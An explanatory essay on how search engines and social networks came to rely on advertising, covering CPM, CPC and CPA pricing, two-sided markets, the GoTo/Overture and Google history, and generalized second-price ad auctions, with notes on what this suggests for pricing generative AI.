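# How search engines and social networks found their business models, and what that suggests about who will pay for generative AI

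## Who can pay for a service that is free to use

Search engines, social networks and generative AI services are free to most of the people who use them. A search engine such as Google finds web pages that match a typed query. A social network such as Facebook shows people what friends and strangers have posted, and a generative AI service such as ChatGPT writes text or makes images on request. The companies that run them spend billions of dollars a year on computers, electricity and staff, so somebody other than the ordinary user has to pay. A company's business model defines who pays, what they pay for, and how the charge is calculated.

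Search engines and social networks came to get most of their revenue from advertising. Generative AI companies have several sources of revenue, and which of them will cover the costs in the long run is not yet clear. Comparing the two kinds of business requires some terms and a little arithmetic, because an advertiser who pays for clicks and a programmer who pays for fragments of text are buying very different things, sometimes from the same company.

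### The possible payers

Users can pay directly, usually through a monthly subscription. They buy access to the service or to a better version of it, such as one with a higher limit on use or no advertisements. For example, a Google One subscription includes the most capable versions of Gemini, Google's language model (the kind of program that produces a chatbot's text), according to the 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*) of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

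Advertisers buy the attention of users, and they pay more for users who are likely to buy something. Alphabet distinguishes two kinds of advertising. Performance advertising is meant to prompt an immediate response, and Alphabet records the revenue when a user engages with the ad. Brand advertising is meant to make a product familiar and liked, and Alphabet records the revenue when the ad appears or a user views it.

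Other businesses can pay to build on the service. A travel company might send its customers' questions to another company's language model and show the answers under its own name. It typically pays for the amount it uses. Alphabet's cloud business, which rents out computing and AI models, earns much of its revenue from usage-based fees.

Buyers of data pay for what users leave behind, such as records of their behaviour or text that can train another company's model. A company can also earn money from data without selling it. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the first quarter of that year, explains that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relies on signals about what people do online to decide which advertisements to show them. Meta then earns money from the data through what advertisers pay.

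Sellers can owe a commission when the service brings them a customer or handles the sale. Commissions need some care in the accounts. When someone buys an app through Google Play, Google's app store, Alphabet counts only its own service fee as revenue. When it places an advertisement on a partner's website, it generally counts the advertiser's whole payment as revenue and the partner's share as a cost. So $100 of app sales with a $15 fee would appear as $15 of revenue, while $100 of advertising of which $70 goes to the partner would appear as $100, even though the company keeps $15 in one case and $30 in the other. (The amounts are invented; the accounting rule is Alphabet's.)

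Finally, investors buy a share of any future profits. Their money is not revenue, but it pays the bills and lets a company keep a service free while it looks for someone else to charge.

Companies differ widely in how many of these payers they have. Meta earned $55.0 billion of its $56.3 billion in revenue from advertising in the first quarter of 2026, or about 98%. Alphabet has subscribers, cloud customers and app developers as well as advertisers, but it warns that its margins outside advertising are generally lower.

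### Three ways to price an advertisement

An advertiser can pay for displays, clicks or results. Cost per mille (CPM, from the Latin for thousand) is the price of a thousand displays of an advertisement, which company accounts often call impressions. Cost per click (CPC) is the price of each click. Cost per action (CPA) is charged only when a user does something specified, such as buying or signing up.

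Two rates connect these prices. The click-through rate is the share of displays that lead to a click, and the conversion rate is the share of clicks that lead to the action the advertiser wants. Suppose a shoe shop pays $100 for 10,000 displays. With a click-through rate of 1% it gets 100 clicks, and with a conversion rate of 5% those clicks bring five sales.

| Price | How to calculate it | In the example |
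|---|---|---|
| CPM | 1,000 × spending ÷ displays | $10 |
| CPC | CPM ÷ (1,000 × click-through rate) | $1 |
| CPA | CPC ÷ conversion rate | $20 |

An advertiser can also convert a cost per sale (CPA) into a cost per thousand displays (CPM): CPM = 1,000 × click-through rate × conversion rate × CPA. If the shop earns $30 on a pair of shoes before advertising costs, it can pay at most $30 per sale. At these rates, that is $1.50 per click, or $15 per thousand displays. The shop can therefore compare a website that charges by the display with one that charges by the click.

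The three prices are equivalent only as long as the rates hold. If the rates change, the choice of price determines who loses. Suppose the click-through rate in the example falls to 0.5%. A shop that pays a $10 CPM still spends $100 but gets only 50 clicks, so each click costs it $2 and each sale $40. A shop that pays $1 per click spends only $50, so the website earns $50 less. Under CPA, the website's revenue also depends on what happens after the click, including things it can't control, like the shop's prices or a clumsy checkout page.

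Large companies sell advertising on more than one basis and report an average price. Meta charges either for displays or for actions such as clicks, and its average price per advertisement is all advertising revenue divided by the number of advertisements delivered. Multiplied by a thousand, that is in effect an average CPM. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of displays rose by 19% on the year before and the average price by 12%, so advertising revenue rose by 33% (1.19 × 1.12 ≈ 1.33). Every advertising business grows by showing more advertisements, charging more for each one, or both.

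### Why it can pay to charge users nothing

Advertisers pay a newspaper to reach its readers. Economists call this a two-sided market, in which a business serves two groups and can charge one to subsidise the other. *Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) gives a stricter test. A market is two-sided if the volume of dealings between the groups depends on how the total charge is split between them, and not only on its size. The paper's example of a split that makes no difference is sales tax, because the shop price adjusts whether the law collects the tax from the merchant or the customer. Users and advertisers have no price between them that could adjust in this way. If a social network charged users a cent for every advertisement they saw and charged advertisers a cent less, some users would leave, because advertisers would not pass the saving on to them.

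The effect on prices is easiest to see in a version of the model where the members of each group differ only in how much they value joining. An ordinary business bases its price on *C*, the cost of serving one more customer. In this version, the platform bases its price for users on *C* − *bN*, where *N* is the number of advertisers and *b* is what each of them gains from having one more user to reach. When the advertisers' combined gain is larger than the cost of serving the user, *C* − *bN* is negative, and the most profitable price for users can be zero or even below zero, as when credit card holders receive cash back. Evans and Schmalensee (2007), in *The Industrial Organization of Markets with Two-Sided Platforms*, describe such lopsided pricing as prevalent in two-sided industries, though not universal.

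In an invented example, a user costs $2 a year to serve and brings in $10 from advertisers, so each user of the free service contributes $8. A $3 annual fee would raise that to $11 for each user who stays. At least 73 out of 100 users would have to stay for the fee to be worth charging.

None of this settles which side should pay. Rochet and Tirole (2002), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, list internet portals, newspapers and free television as businesses that subsidise their audience and profit from advertisers. The same list includes makers of video game consoles, who make their money from game developers rather than players, and makers of computer operating systems, who make theirs from users rather than developers. A company with a language model has users and developers and may have advertisers too, so it can find a precedent for almost any arrangement. Rochet and Tirole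 also caution that labels like "loss leader" depend on how a company divides its shared costs between the two sides, which is partly arbitrary.

Users of a free service give some of their attention to advertisements. How much they give depends on the ad load, meaning the number or share of places on a page, in a feed or in a conversation that go to advertisements. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports a 66-day experiment on more than five million users of an Android app store in an Asian country. The store showed randomly chosen groups between one and six paid results above the ordinary search results. Compared with one advertisement, six raised revenue per user by 43%, but cut app installs by up to 5% and daily engagement by up to 2.2%. Searches per user rose by as much as 3%, probably because people had to look harder for what they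 wanted.

On those numbers more advertising looks like a bargain for the store, but the store holds over 70% of its market, so its users had few other places to go. A service with close rivals could well lose more. Also, 66 days is not long for people to change their habits. Results varied a lot between searches, and where advertisements seldom led to an install, extra places brought in no extra revenue. When Rashid and Yoganarasimhan let a program choose the ad load for each query from recent results, it earned about as much as a fixed load of five advertisements, with around 3% more installs. Revenue and usefulness do conflict, but how much depends partly on how well the advertisements fit.

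### From revenue to profit

One piece of accounting ties all of this together:

Profit = users × (revenue per user − cost of serving a user) − fixed costs

Revenue per user is a period's revenue divided by the number of users in that period, so interpreting it requires knowing which users the company counted. For the same business, counting everyone who came at least once in a month gives more users, and therefore lower revenue per user, than counting those who came on a given day. Fixed costs, such as research or training a model, do not depend on the number of users. The most important factor is whether revenue per user exceeds the cost of serving each user. If it does, enough users will eventually cover any fixed cost, but if it falls short, every additional user makes the loss bigger.

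Meta's accounts illustrate the identity. The company divides its apps' quarterly revenue by their average number of daily users, counting a person who uses both Facebook and Instagram as one user. In the first quarter of 2026 this was $15.66, which implies about 3.57 billion daily users. Cost of revenue, the expense of delivering Meta's products, was $10.2 billion, or roughly $2.86 per user. The difference of $12.80 per user, multiplied by the number of users, is $45.7 billion. Subtracting $23.2 billion for research, marketing and administration and adding $0.4 billion of revenue from headsets and other hardware gives the $22.9 billion operating profit that Meta reported. The match with the identity is approximate because cost of revenue includes the hardware and because servers cost money even when nobody visits.

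The same accounts show why a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, can be misleading. Meta's revenue per daily user was $16.56 in the last quarter of 2025. Four times that is $66.24, but the actual total for the four quarters of 2025 was $57.03, and revenue per user fell in the next quarter. If a company is growing fast, its run rate will also be far above its revenue over the past year. The term has no standard definition either. Companies usually scale up revenue but sometimes use bookings, which are orders customers have placed, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis of the finances of the AI company Anthropic.

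The cost of serving a user includes traffic acquisition cost, which is what a search company pays other sites, browsers and phone makers for sending it searches or showing its advertisements. It also includes payments for videos and other content, and the servers, energy and network capacity behind the service, according to the glossary in Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*.

The computing cost of serving a web page or a page of search results was nearly negligible. Building the site or the index is expensive, but that work serves everybody, and the economist Hal Varian observes in *The economics of Internet search* that one more query adds very little cost. A language model has to compute each answer afresh, piece by piece, so every reply uses time on costly chips. Alphabet expects its infrastructure costs to rise significantly because AI products need more computing than its older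 ones.

If the cost of serving a user in the invented example rises from $2 to $9, a free user contributes $1 instead of $8, and a user who pays the $3 fee contributes $4. The fee is then worth charging if 26 users in 100 stay, rather than 73. Advertising can still support the free version, but the case for giving the service away is much weaker.

Language models read and write in pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words. A business that builds on a model generally pays one price for each token it sends and another for each token it gets back. Tokens also drive the inference cost, which is what the company that runs the model spends on computing to answer users, rather than to train the model. The number of tokens per task can vary enormously. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst explains that customers now have AI agents (programs that carry out many steps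 on their own) do more of each job, so each task uses more tokens and costs more.

As with advertisements, the unit of pricing determines who carries the risk. A subscriber pays the same for ten requests as for a thousand, so the company bears the cost of heavy use within the limits of the plan. The customer bears that cost when the company charges per token. Outcome pricing, which charges for a finished result such as a resolved customer request, shifts the cost back to the company. If the model needs three attempts, the company pays for computing three times and collects once. This resembles cost-per-action advertising, except that a model's failed attempt still uses computing, while showing an ad that leads to no sale costs a website almost nothing.

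## How search engines came to sell clicks, 1994 to 2004

The first search engines earned money like other websites, by selling banners. A banner is a rectangular picture advertisement that users can click to reach the advertiser's site. HotWired, an online magazine, ran some of the earliest in October 1994 and charged the telephone company AT&T $30,000 for three months. With no market price to go by, its staff more or less guessed what to charge, according to the trade publication Digiday. The founder of the agency behind AT&T's banner recalled that, at first, about 44% of the people who saw it clicked on it. Staff had to count the displays by hand.

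Websites settled on charging advertisers per thousand displays (CPM), which was the general rule until 1998, according to *Sponsored search* (Jansen and Mullen, 2008). Search engines benefited from this at first. They dominated web advertising in 1996 because companies new to the web did not know where else to run a campaign, according to a report in The Independent. AltaVista, one of the best-known search engines, carried no advertisements until December 1996.

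Display pricing suits a magazine better than a search engine. A magazine's readers stay and turn the pages, each of which can carry another banner, but people use a search engine to get to another site. Suppose a hypothetical search engine shows one banner per page and charges $20 per thousand views, or two cents per view. A user who finds the right link on the first page brings in two cents, while one who has to look through four pages brings in eight. Better results would therefore reduce the revenue from each search, at least in the short run.

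Yahoo, Excite and AltaVista tried to keep visitors from leaving by becoming portals, general-purpose sites with news, auctions and even online tax returns, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pay-Per-Click Concept Gets GoTo.com Farther*. Danny Sullivan, who edited the website Search Engine Watch, told the newspaper that these companies had come to see everyone who searched and then left as lost revenue.

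### Early attempts to sell results and clicks

A search engine could also sell places among the results themselves. In 1996 Open Text, a Canadian software company with a web search engine, offered advertisers preferred listings for search terms they chose. Users and journalists objected that money should not buy a place in search results, and the company soon gave up the scheme.

In the same year a few companies tried charging by the click, including LinkStar, an internet directory, and Yahoo. Yahoo agreed to charge the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble when people clicked on its banners, not each time the banners were shown. Daniel Fain and Jan Pedersen describe the deal in a 2006 history of sponsored search. Yahoo (1996) praised banners for building brand awareness when it announced the campaign, but did not mention the terms.

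Few websites wanted to follow. Charging by the click would have reduced their revenue whenever the click-through rate fell, and with ordinary banners they could do little to prevent that. Advertising networks, which sell space on many sites at once, were reluctant to accept per-click deals because they could not forecast the revenue, according to a chapter on internet businesses for children published by the National Academies. They had good reason to worry, because click-through rates had by then fallen so far that advertisers from outside the internet industry doubted whether banners worked at all.

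### GoTo buys clicks and resells them

GoTo.com combined the two unpopular ideas. Idealab, Bill Gross's company for starting and funding internet businesses, launched it in June 1998. (It changed its name to Overture in 2001.) Advertisers bid for search terms, and GoTo listed them from highest bid to lowest. An advertiser paid its bid each time a user clicked on its listing and nothing otherwise. GoTo showed ordinary results from another search company, Inktomi, below the paid listings.

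In April 2000 a search for "golf clubs" produced 240 results, according to the Los Angeles Times. The first was a shop that paid $1.48 per click, the hundredth paid one cent, and about 140 more paid nothing. In a search for "heart disease," a commercial medical site had bought first place for $1.01, while the American Heart Association, which had not paid, came 46th.

Gross argued that the site willing to pay most for a visitor was probably the most serious about serving one. InternetNews' *Should Search For More Revenues, Not IPO Cash*, published in 1999, objected that many people search for information and don't want to buy anything. When AltaVista introduced its own paid listings in April 1999, the reaction was hostile, partly because the sales letters gave the impression that paid and unpaid results would look alike, according to Search Engine Watch. GoTo had it easier than AltaVista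 or Open Text because it had no reputation for impartial results to lose.

GoTo needed users and advertisers at the same time, and it had neither. Gross's solution was to buy visitors and resell them at a loss. John Battelle tells the story in an excerpt from his book *The Search* on Battelle Media. In 1998, websites sold clicks for five to ten cents each, whoever the visitor was. Gross thought a visitor who had just typed "camera" was worth far more than that to a camera shop, but no shop had ever bought such visitors. So GoTo bought visitors at the going rate and sold them to advertisers for as little as one cent each, losing several cents each time.

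Gross expected two things to close the gap. Advertisers who made money from one-cent clicks would bid against each other for the top places and push the price up. GoTo's cost per search would fall, because some visitors would bookmark the site and come back without GoTo paying for them again. By his account, the average price of a click overtook the average cost of acquiring a searcher in about six months, rather than the two years he had planned for.

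Bids did rise quickly. InternetNews' *GoTo.com Claims More than 1,000 Advertisers* (1998) reported that some advertisers were paying up to a dollar within a month of the launch. By April 2000 the average bid was 17 cents. But the six months are Gross's own recollection, and they refer only to the cost of visitors, not the whole company's costs. Overture's *Form 10-K* for 2002 gives a net loss of $14.0 million on revenue of $0.8 million in 1998, and of $29.3 million on $26.8 million in 1999. In 2000 the company lost $459 million, most of it from writing down intangible assets and other accounting charges. It made its first annual profit, $20.2 million, in 2001.

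The per-click price brought in advertisers who had never bought a banner. GoTo had more than 25,000 advertisers in the spring of 2000. Yahoo, a far better-known site, had 3,550 at the end of 1999, and DoubleClick, which placed banners on sites throughout the web, had 4,400. A typical GoTo advertiser bid on 40 or 50 terms and spent $600 a month for about 3,500 visitors, or about 17 cents each. Companies of this size could rarely afford a banner campaign, and GoTo let them open an account online without speaking to a salesperson.

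GoTo also changed how it acquired users. From December 1998 it let any website put GoTo's search on its pages for free and earn money from the clicks. By the summer of 1999 more than 80,000 sites had joined, according to InternetNews' *GoTo.com Claims 10,000 Advertisers*. Larger partners followed, including the portals that had lost interest in search. In 2002 Overture sold 2.2 billion clicks at an average of 31 cents, up from 1.4 billion at 20 cents the year before. It paid 58% of its revenue, or about 18 cents per click, to the sites that supplied the users. These traffic acquisition costs were by far Overture's largest expense. Traffic from Yahoo and Microsoft alone generated about 60% of its revenue.

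### Google, from licences to clicks

Google, by contrast, entered the same market with a search engine that people liked but hardly any revenue. Its first business model was licensing, in which other websites paid to use its search technology. Google's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004), filed before the company sold shares to the public, dates the start of licensing to the first quarter of 1999 and the start of advertising to 2000. All of Google's $220,000 in revenue for 1999 therefore came from licences and similar sales. Running the service cost $908,000 that year, excluding spending on research and sales staff.

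In the first quarter of 2000, Google introduced Premium Sponsorships, although its founders had warned two years earlier that advertising could corrupt a search engine. These short text advertisements appeared above the results for particular search terms. Google's sales staff sold them to large advertisers, who paid each time an advertisement was shown.

AdWords followed in October 2000. It let anyone with a credit card write an advertisement, choose the search terms and see it appear beside the results. About 350 advertisers had taken part in a trial, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AdWords Turns 15*. Google still charged for displaying advertisements, at $10 to $15 per thousand displays, according to InternetNews' *Google Launches Self-Service Ad Program* (2000).

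Google had targeted text advertisements and a self-service system more than a year before it began selling clicks in February 2002, with a new version of AdWords called AdWords Select. Google (2002) announced that advertisers would pay only for clicks and that, unlike other per-click services, it would rank advertisements by how often users clicked on them as well as by bid. InternetNews' *Google Edges Closer to Overture Formula* (2002) described the pricing as part of Google's effort to home in on Overture. Large advertisers could still buy Premium Sponsorships by the display until the end of 2003, but most had voluntarily switched to paying for clicks by then.

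The last step was to sell advertisements on other companies' pages, which Google did through a programme called AdSense. AdSense for search, which places advertisements beside the search results on partners' sites, began in the first quarter of 2002. AdSense for content began a year later and matches advertisements to the subject of a page, such as a review or a blog post. According to the founders' letter in Google's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004), AdSense for content started as a side project in the one day a week that Google encouraged employees to spend on their own ideas. Advertisers paid by the click for both, and Google passed most of the money to the site.

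| Year | Net revenue | Net profit or loss | Advertising's share of revenue | Licensing and other revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $220,000 | −$6.1m | none | $220,000 |
| 2000 | $19.1m | −$14.7m | no breakdown | no breakdown |
| 2001 | $86.4m | $7.0m | 77% | $19.5m |
| 2002 | $347.8m | $99.7m | 92% | $28.6m |
| 2003 | $961.9m | $105.6m | 95% | $45.3m |

Google's revenue figures for these years exclude most of what it paid to partner sites, so they are not comparable with Alphabet's today, which include the partners' share. Net profit barely rose in 2003 because Google recorded $229 million in costs for shares and options given to staff, but operating profit nearly doubled, from $186 million to $342 million.

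Google's revenue from licences and other products more than doubled between 2001 and 2003, but its advertising revenue grew almost fourteenfold, from $66.9 million to $916.6 million. By 2003, licences and other products made up only 5% of the total. Even the licence to Yahoo, which had used Google's search technology since June 2000, brought in less than 3% of Google's revenue that year.

AdSense also reversed the direction of payment. Websites paid Google to license its search engine, but Google paid the websites that joined AdSense and charged them no fee. Although Google kept only a small part of what advertisers spent there, its revenue from partner sites rose from $12.3 million in 2002 to $144.4 million in 2003, over three times what it got from licensing. A website's budget for search technology limits what it can pay for a licence, while a share of advertising spending has no such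 limit and grows as more people search.

### What Overture could not keep

AOL, then a leading American internet provider, had used Overture's paid listings since October 2000. Overture had originally paid AOL $50 million to supply them and had probably earned back more than that, according to InternetNews' *Overture Ekes Out Another Week in AOL Deal*. In May 2002, less than three months after Google began to sell clicks, AOL replaced both Overture and Inktomi, its supplier of unpaid results, with Google, as Search Engine Watch's *Overture & Inktomi Out, Google In At AOL* reported.

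Google's co-founder Larry Page said that month in Stanford eCorner's *Partnerships* (2002) that Overture had offered more money, but that AOL preferred Google's ideas for other services AOL could offer its customers. Page had an interest in this version, and AOL may also have judged that Google's advertisements would earn more over the life of the contract. Whatever AOL's reasons, when a contract ended Overture could lose a major source of users to a company that had only just adopted Overture's way of charging.

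Overture's shares plunged, but its business held up. It had just renewed its contract with Yahoo for three years, and it raised its revenue forecast for 2002, InternetNews' *Overture Sticks to its Mission* reported. The damage is clearer in what Overture had to pay the partners it kept. Its traffic acquisition costs rose from 56% of revenue in 2001 to 64% by the middle of 2003. In April 2003 the company still expected revenue of $1 billion for the year, but a profit of only $22 million to $26 million, partly because of these costs, according to InternetNews' *Overture Sees Lower Earnings* (2003).

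Google overtook Overture in 2002, the year it changed its pricing, when measured by net revenue, which excludes payments for traffic. Google's net revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $348 million in 2002, while Overture's rose from $126 million to $283 million. Overture reported a larger total for 2002, $668 million, because it counted everything its advertisers paid. Google's operating profit that year was 54% of net revenue, compared with 32% for Overture.

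Most of the difference arose because Google had its own audience. In 2002 it earned 96% of its advertising revenue on its own sites, where it owed nobody a share. Overture got nearly all its users from other companies, which could all ask for better terms once there was a second bidder. To depend less on them, Overture agreed in February 2003 to buy two search engines, AltaVista and the web search unit of the Norwegian company Fast.

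Five months later Yahoo agreed to buy Overture for about $1.6 billion in shares and cash, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Yahoo supplied about a third of Overture's revenue, according to InternetNews' *Overture Sees Continued Search Growth*, so the largest part of what Overture paid for traffic would now stay within one company. Search advertising was worth about $2 billion a year, almost a quarter of all online advertising sales, according to an estimate in The Economist. Yahoo, the best-known portal on the web, had been relying on Overture for its paid listings and Google for its search results, and owned neither service.

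Overture had one legal defence against imitators, an American patent it had obtained in 2001 on its system for bidding for places in search results. In April 2002, two months after Google started charging by the click, Overture sued it for infringement. Google denied infringing the patent and argued that it was invalid. In August 2004, shortly before Google's shares went on sale, Google and Yahoo settled the case before the court had decided either question, along with a separate dispute about shares that Yahoo claimed from an agreement of 2000. Google took a licence to the patent and issued shares to Yahoo, according to Yahoo's statement, *Yahoo! and Google Resolve Disputes* (2004).

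Yahoo received 2.7 million Google shares in the settlement, worth between $291 million and $365 million at the price range Google then expected, the Taipei Times (2004) reported. The companies did not disclose how much of this was for the patent, according to InternetNews' *Yahoo and Google Settle*. Even if it was all for the patent, the amount was less than Google's revenue of $390 million for the first quarter of 2004. Yahoo already held 5.5 million Google shares from a $10 million investment in June 2000, according to the Associated Press' *Google To Give Yahoo More Stock To Settle Patent Dispute* (2004). At the same prices, these were worth about twice as much as the settlement.

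GoTo's model was easy to copy, at least for a company that had something to add to it. Anybody could see how GoTo worked, and by the spring of 2000 it had imitators such as Kanoodle and RocketLinks. They had no large audience, and none of them matched Google's success. Other things mattered besides audience, since Yahoo and AltaVista also had large ones, and Google had changed how advertisements were ranked as well as copying GoTo's pricing. But Overture's patent and its lead of nearly four years did not protect it from a rival whose users came directly to the rival's own site.

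### Why the unit of sale mattered

Every large search company was selling advertising on its search engine by the end of 1996, but several concluded that search was not much of a business. Charging by the click changed their view, because it made money from sending people to other sites, which is what a good search engine does. GoTo "loves people to leave their site because that's when they make money", Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times. A company that sold clicks no longer needed a portal to keep users on its site.

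Charging by the click also solved a pricing problem. GoTo's advertisers were bidding on 500,000 search terms in 2000, and a visitor who types "mortgage" is worth much more to some advertiser than one who types the name of a song. To illustrate with invented click-through rates, suppose 2% of the people who search for golf clubs click on the shop that pays $1.48 per click. The search engine earns almost three cents per display, equivalent to a CPM of $29.60, which is two to three times what Google was charging in 2000. If another term attracts bids of ten cents and 1% of users click, a display earns a tenth of a cent. A search engine could in principle charge a different CPM for every term, but the advertiser would then have to guess how many people would click on each one. A small shop has no way to do that, but it does know roughly what a visitor is worth.

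Unlike a website with ordinary banners, a search engine can reduce the risk that nobody clicks. Users type what they are looking for, so the search engine can show advertisements that match and drop those that people ignore. This is probably why per-click pricing spread in search after most sellers of banners had rejected it.

Google's accounts support only part of this argument. The company made its first profit in 2001, when it still charged by the display, so charging by the click was not what made it profitable. Its growth did not speed up in percentage terms either. Revenue multiplied by 4.5 in 2001 and by 4.0 in 2002, though the 2002 growth was from a much larger base. Google attributed that year's growth mainly to selling more clicks and displays, not to higher fees. It credited the new pricing with a significant increase in the number of advertisers, but it also gained AOL's users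 that year, and its figures do not separate the two effects. Sullivan recalls in *2000 In Review*, a later retrospective, that AdWords "especially took off" with the change to clicks.

The number of advertisers may be the best evidence. AdWords began with about 350, and three years later Google had some 150,000, according to eWeek. Display-priced advertising on the web had never attracted nearly as many, even at Yahoo. With so many buyers, Google could sell clicks on a wide range of searches, including those too obscure for a salesperson to sell.

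## How an auction sets the price of a search advertisement

Advertisers bid an amount per click for each search term. Their bids depend on what they will have to pay if they win, so the rule that turns bids into prices affects what the search engine earns.

### Paying your own bid

GoTo, later renamed Overture, ranked advertisers by bid and charged each one its full bid for every click, which economists call a first-price auction. Advertisers could change their bids at any time, and under this rule they nearly always had a reason to.

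*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) illustrates the problem with three advertisers and two places. Suppose they are an airline, a hotel and a surf school bidding on the word "Hawaii". The top place brings 200 clicks an hour and the lower place 100. A click is worth $10 to the airline, $4 to the hotel and $2 to the surf school. The surf school can't bid more than $2 without losing money, so the hotel bids $2.01 to be sure of a place. The airline then needs only $2.02 to be on top. The hotel answers with $2.03, the airline with $2.04, and so on.

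The bids stop rising when the lower place becomes more profitable for the hotel. At $3 a click, the top place earns the hotel $1 on each of 200 clicks, or $200 an hour. The lower place at $2.01 earns it $1.99 on each of 100 clicks, or $199. Once the price passes $3, the hotel drops its bid back to $2.01. The airline then has no reason to pay more than $2.02, and the bids start rising again.

Real advertisers behaved in much the same way. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, studied bids on 1,000 of Overture's top search terms from June 2002 to June 2003. For most terms, most of the time, the highest bids rose gradually and then dropped suddenly, forming a sawtooth pattern. Software such as Overture's own "autobid" program made this worse. The program raised an advertiser's bid by a cent whenever that would win a better place, and lowered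 it whenever the advertiser could keep its place for less.

In theory, this could cost a search engine a lot of money. Suppose two advertisers compete for one place, a click is worth 60 cents to one and 80 cents to the other, and the minimum bid is five cents. If the price stays at each step between five and 60 cents for the same length of time, the search engine earns an average of 32.5 cents per click. If both advertisers bid what a click was worth to them and the winner paid the loser's bid, the search engine would earn 60 cents.

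The estimated loss in practice was much smaller. Edelman and Ostrovsky calculated what Overture would have earned under an auction that gives advertisers no reason to hide what a click is worth to them. On search terms that averaged ten or more bidders, revenue would have been about 7% to 9% higher. But on the typical term it would have been about a third lower, probably because a rule that bases prices on rivals' bids collects little when there are few rivals. Edelman and Ostrovsky think the busy terms are the better guide, since the number of bidders on valuable terms was growing, and they consider all their estimates lower bounds. Even so, there is stronger evidence that Overture's rule wasted everybody's effort than that it cost Overture much money.

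The rule also favoured whoever could change bids fastest. If the airline has a bidding program and the other two change their bids once a day, the hotel can never hold the top place, so it has no reason to bid more than $2.01. The search engine then gets at most $2.02 a click, even if clicks become far more valuable to the airline and the hotel.

### Paying the next bid

When Google began to sell clicks in 2002, it charged each advertiser just enough to keep its position, which in the simplest version is one cent more than the next bid below. This is called a generalized second-price auction because it takes the familiar auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and extends it to several positions. Overture later switched to it too.

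If all three advertisers in the Hawaii example bid what a click is worth to them, the airline pays $4 a click and the hotel $2, ignoring the extra cent. The search engine earns $1,000 an hour, with $800 from the airline and $200 from the hotel. Under the first-price rule it would earn between about $600 and $900 an hour, depending on the point in the cycle. The airline would save nothing by lowering its bid from $10 to $5, so it can leave the bid alone.

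An advertiser can sometimes make more money by bidding less than a click is worth to it. If there were only one place, bidding the full value would be the best strategy, because the bid would decide whether the advertiser won but not what it paid. With several places, the bid also decides which place the advertiser gets, and a lower one may be more profitable. Edelman and colleagues show this by changing one number in their example. Suppose the lower place brings 199 clicks an hour instead of 100. If the airline bids $10, it gets 200 clicks at $4 each and makes $1,200 an hour. If it bids $3, it gets 199 clicks at $2 each and makes $1,592.

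The best bid therefore depends on what others are bidding. *Position Auctions* (Varian, 2005) shows that an advertiser should bid higher only while the extra clicks from moving up a place cost less than they are worth. The airline would pay $398 for 199 clicks and $800 for 200, so the 200th click would cost it $402.

Another type of auction, named Vickrey–Clarke–Groves after three economists, does make honest bidding the best strategy, whatever the other advertisers bid. It charges each advertiser the value that the others lose because of its presence. In the original Hawaii example, the airline pushes the hotel down a place and the surf school off the page. The hotel loses 100 clicks worth $4 each, and the school loses 100 clicks worth $2 each. The airline would therefore pay $600 an hour instead of $800, while the hotel would still pay $200.

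Google's advertising materials referred to William Vickrey, but neither Google nor Yahoo used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction. Edelman and colleagues suggest that it is hard to explain to advertisers and that switching was risky, because the same bids would bring in less money and advertisers might be slow to raise them. The search engines may not have lost revenue by keeping the simpler rule. Edelman and colleagues prove that if bids settle at a point where no advertiser would want to trade places with the one above it, the search engine earns at least as much as it would under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves.

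To test whether bids did settle, Varian examined a random sample of 2,425 Google auctions from a single day. If advertisers bid sensibly, extra clicks should cost more the higher up the page they are, since otherwise some advertisers would be passing up cheaper clicks to buy more expensive ones. The data nearly fitted this pattern, and Varian had to adjust the measure of each advertisement's quality by only 5.8% on average to make the fit exact. For one search term, clicks that seemed to be worth about a dollar cost advertisers about 50 cents.

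Edelman and Ostrovsky found less stability. In the spring of 2005 they checked the top advertisement for ten search terms on Google and Yahoo every seven minutes for 12 days. On both, an advertisement stayed on top for a median of 14 minutes. On Yahoo, two websites about mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, replaced each other 14 times in under three hours, although one advertiser held the top place for "car rent" for almost the entire period. The two studies do not contradict each other, because prices on a given day can look orderly while advertisers keep changing places. The second-price rule seems to have reduced the incentive to manipulate bids, but did not remove it.

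### Ranking by bids and clicks

A search engine that sells clicks earns nothing from an advertisement that nobody clicks, however high the bid. Google therefore ranked advertisements by the bid multiplied by the expected click-through rate. Let *b* be an advertiser's bid and *e* the click-through rate that Google expects its advertisement to have in the top place. With advertisers numbered by their place on the page, the ranking is

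*b*₁*e*₁ ≥ *b*₂*e*₂ ≥ *b*₃*e*₃ …

and the advertiser in place *i* pays the lowest amount per click that would keep it there:

*p*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ₊₁ × *e*ᵢ₊₁ ÷ *e*ᵢ

The product *b* × *e* is in effect what the advertiser offers for one display in the top place. Multiplied by a thousand, it is a CPM. So although advertisers bid for clicks, Google compared their bids by what each display would bring in.

Suppose three advertisers compete for two places, and an advertisement in the second place gets half the clicks it would get in the first. The table compares Google's rule with one that ranks by bid alone and charges each advertiser the next-highest bid.

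| Advertiser | Bid | Expected click-through rate | Bid × rate | Google's rule | Bid alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | 0.05 | $0.10 | 1st, pays $1.20 | 2nd, pays $1.00 |
| B | $3 | 0.02 | $0.06 | 2nd, pays $2.00 | 1st, pays $2.00 |
| C | $1 | 0.04 | $0.04 | not shown | not shown |

Under Google's rule, A pays $0.06 ÷ 0.05 = $1.20 per click and B pays $0.04 ÷ 0.02 = $2.00. The expected revenue per search is the click-through rate times the price, with B's rate halved because it is in second place:

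0.05 × $1.20 + 0.01 × $2.00 = $0.08

When bid alone decides, B is first and A second, and the revenue is

0.02 × $2.00 + 0.025 × $1.00 = $0.065

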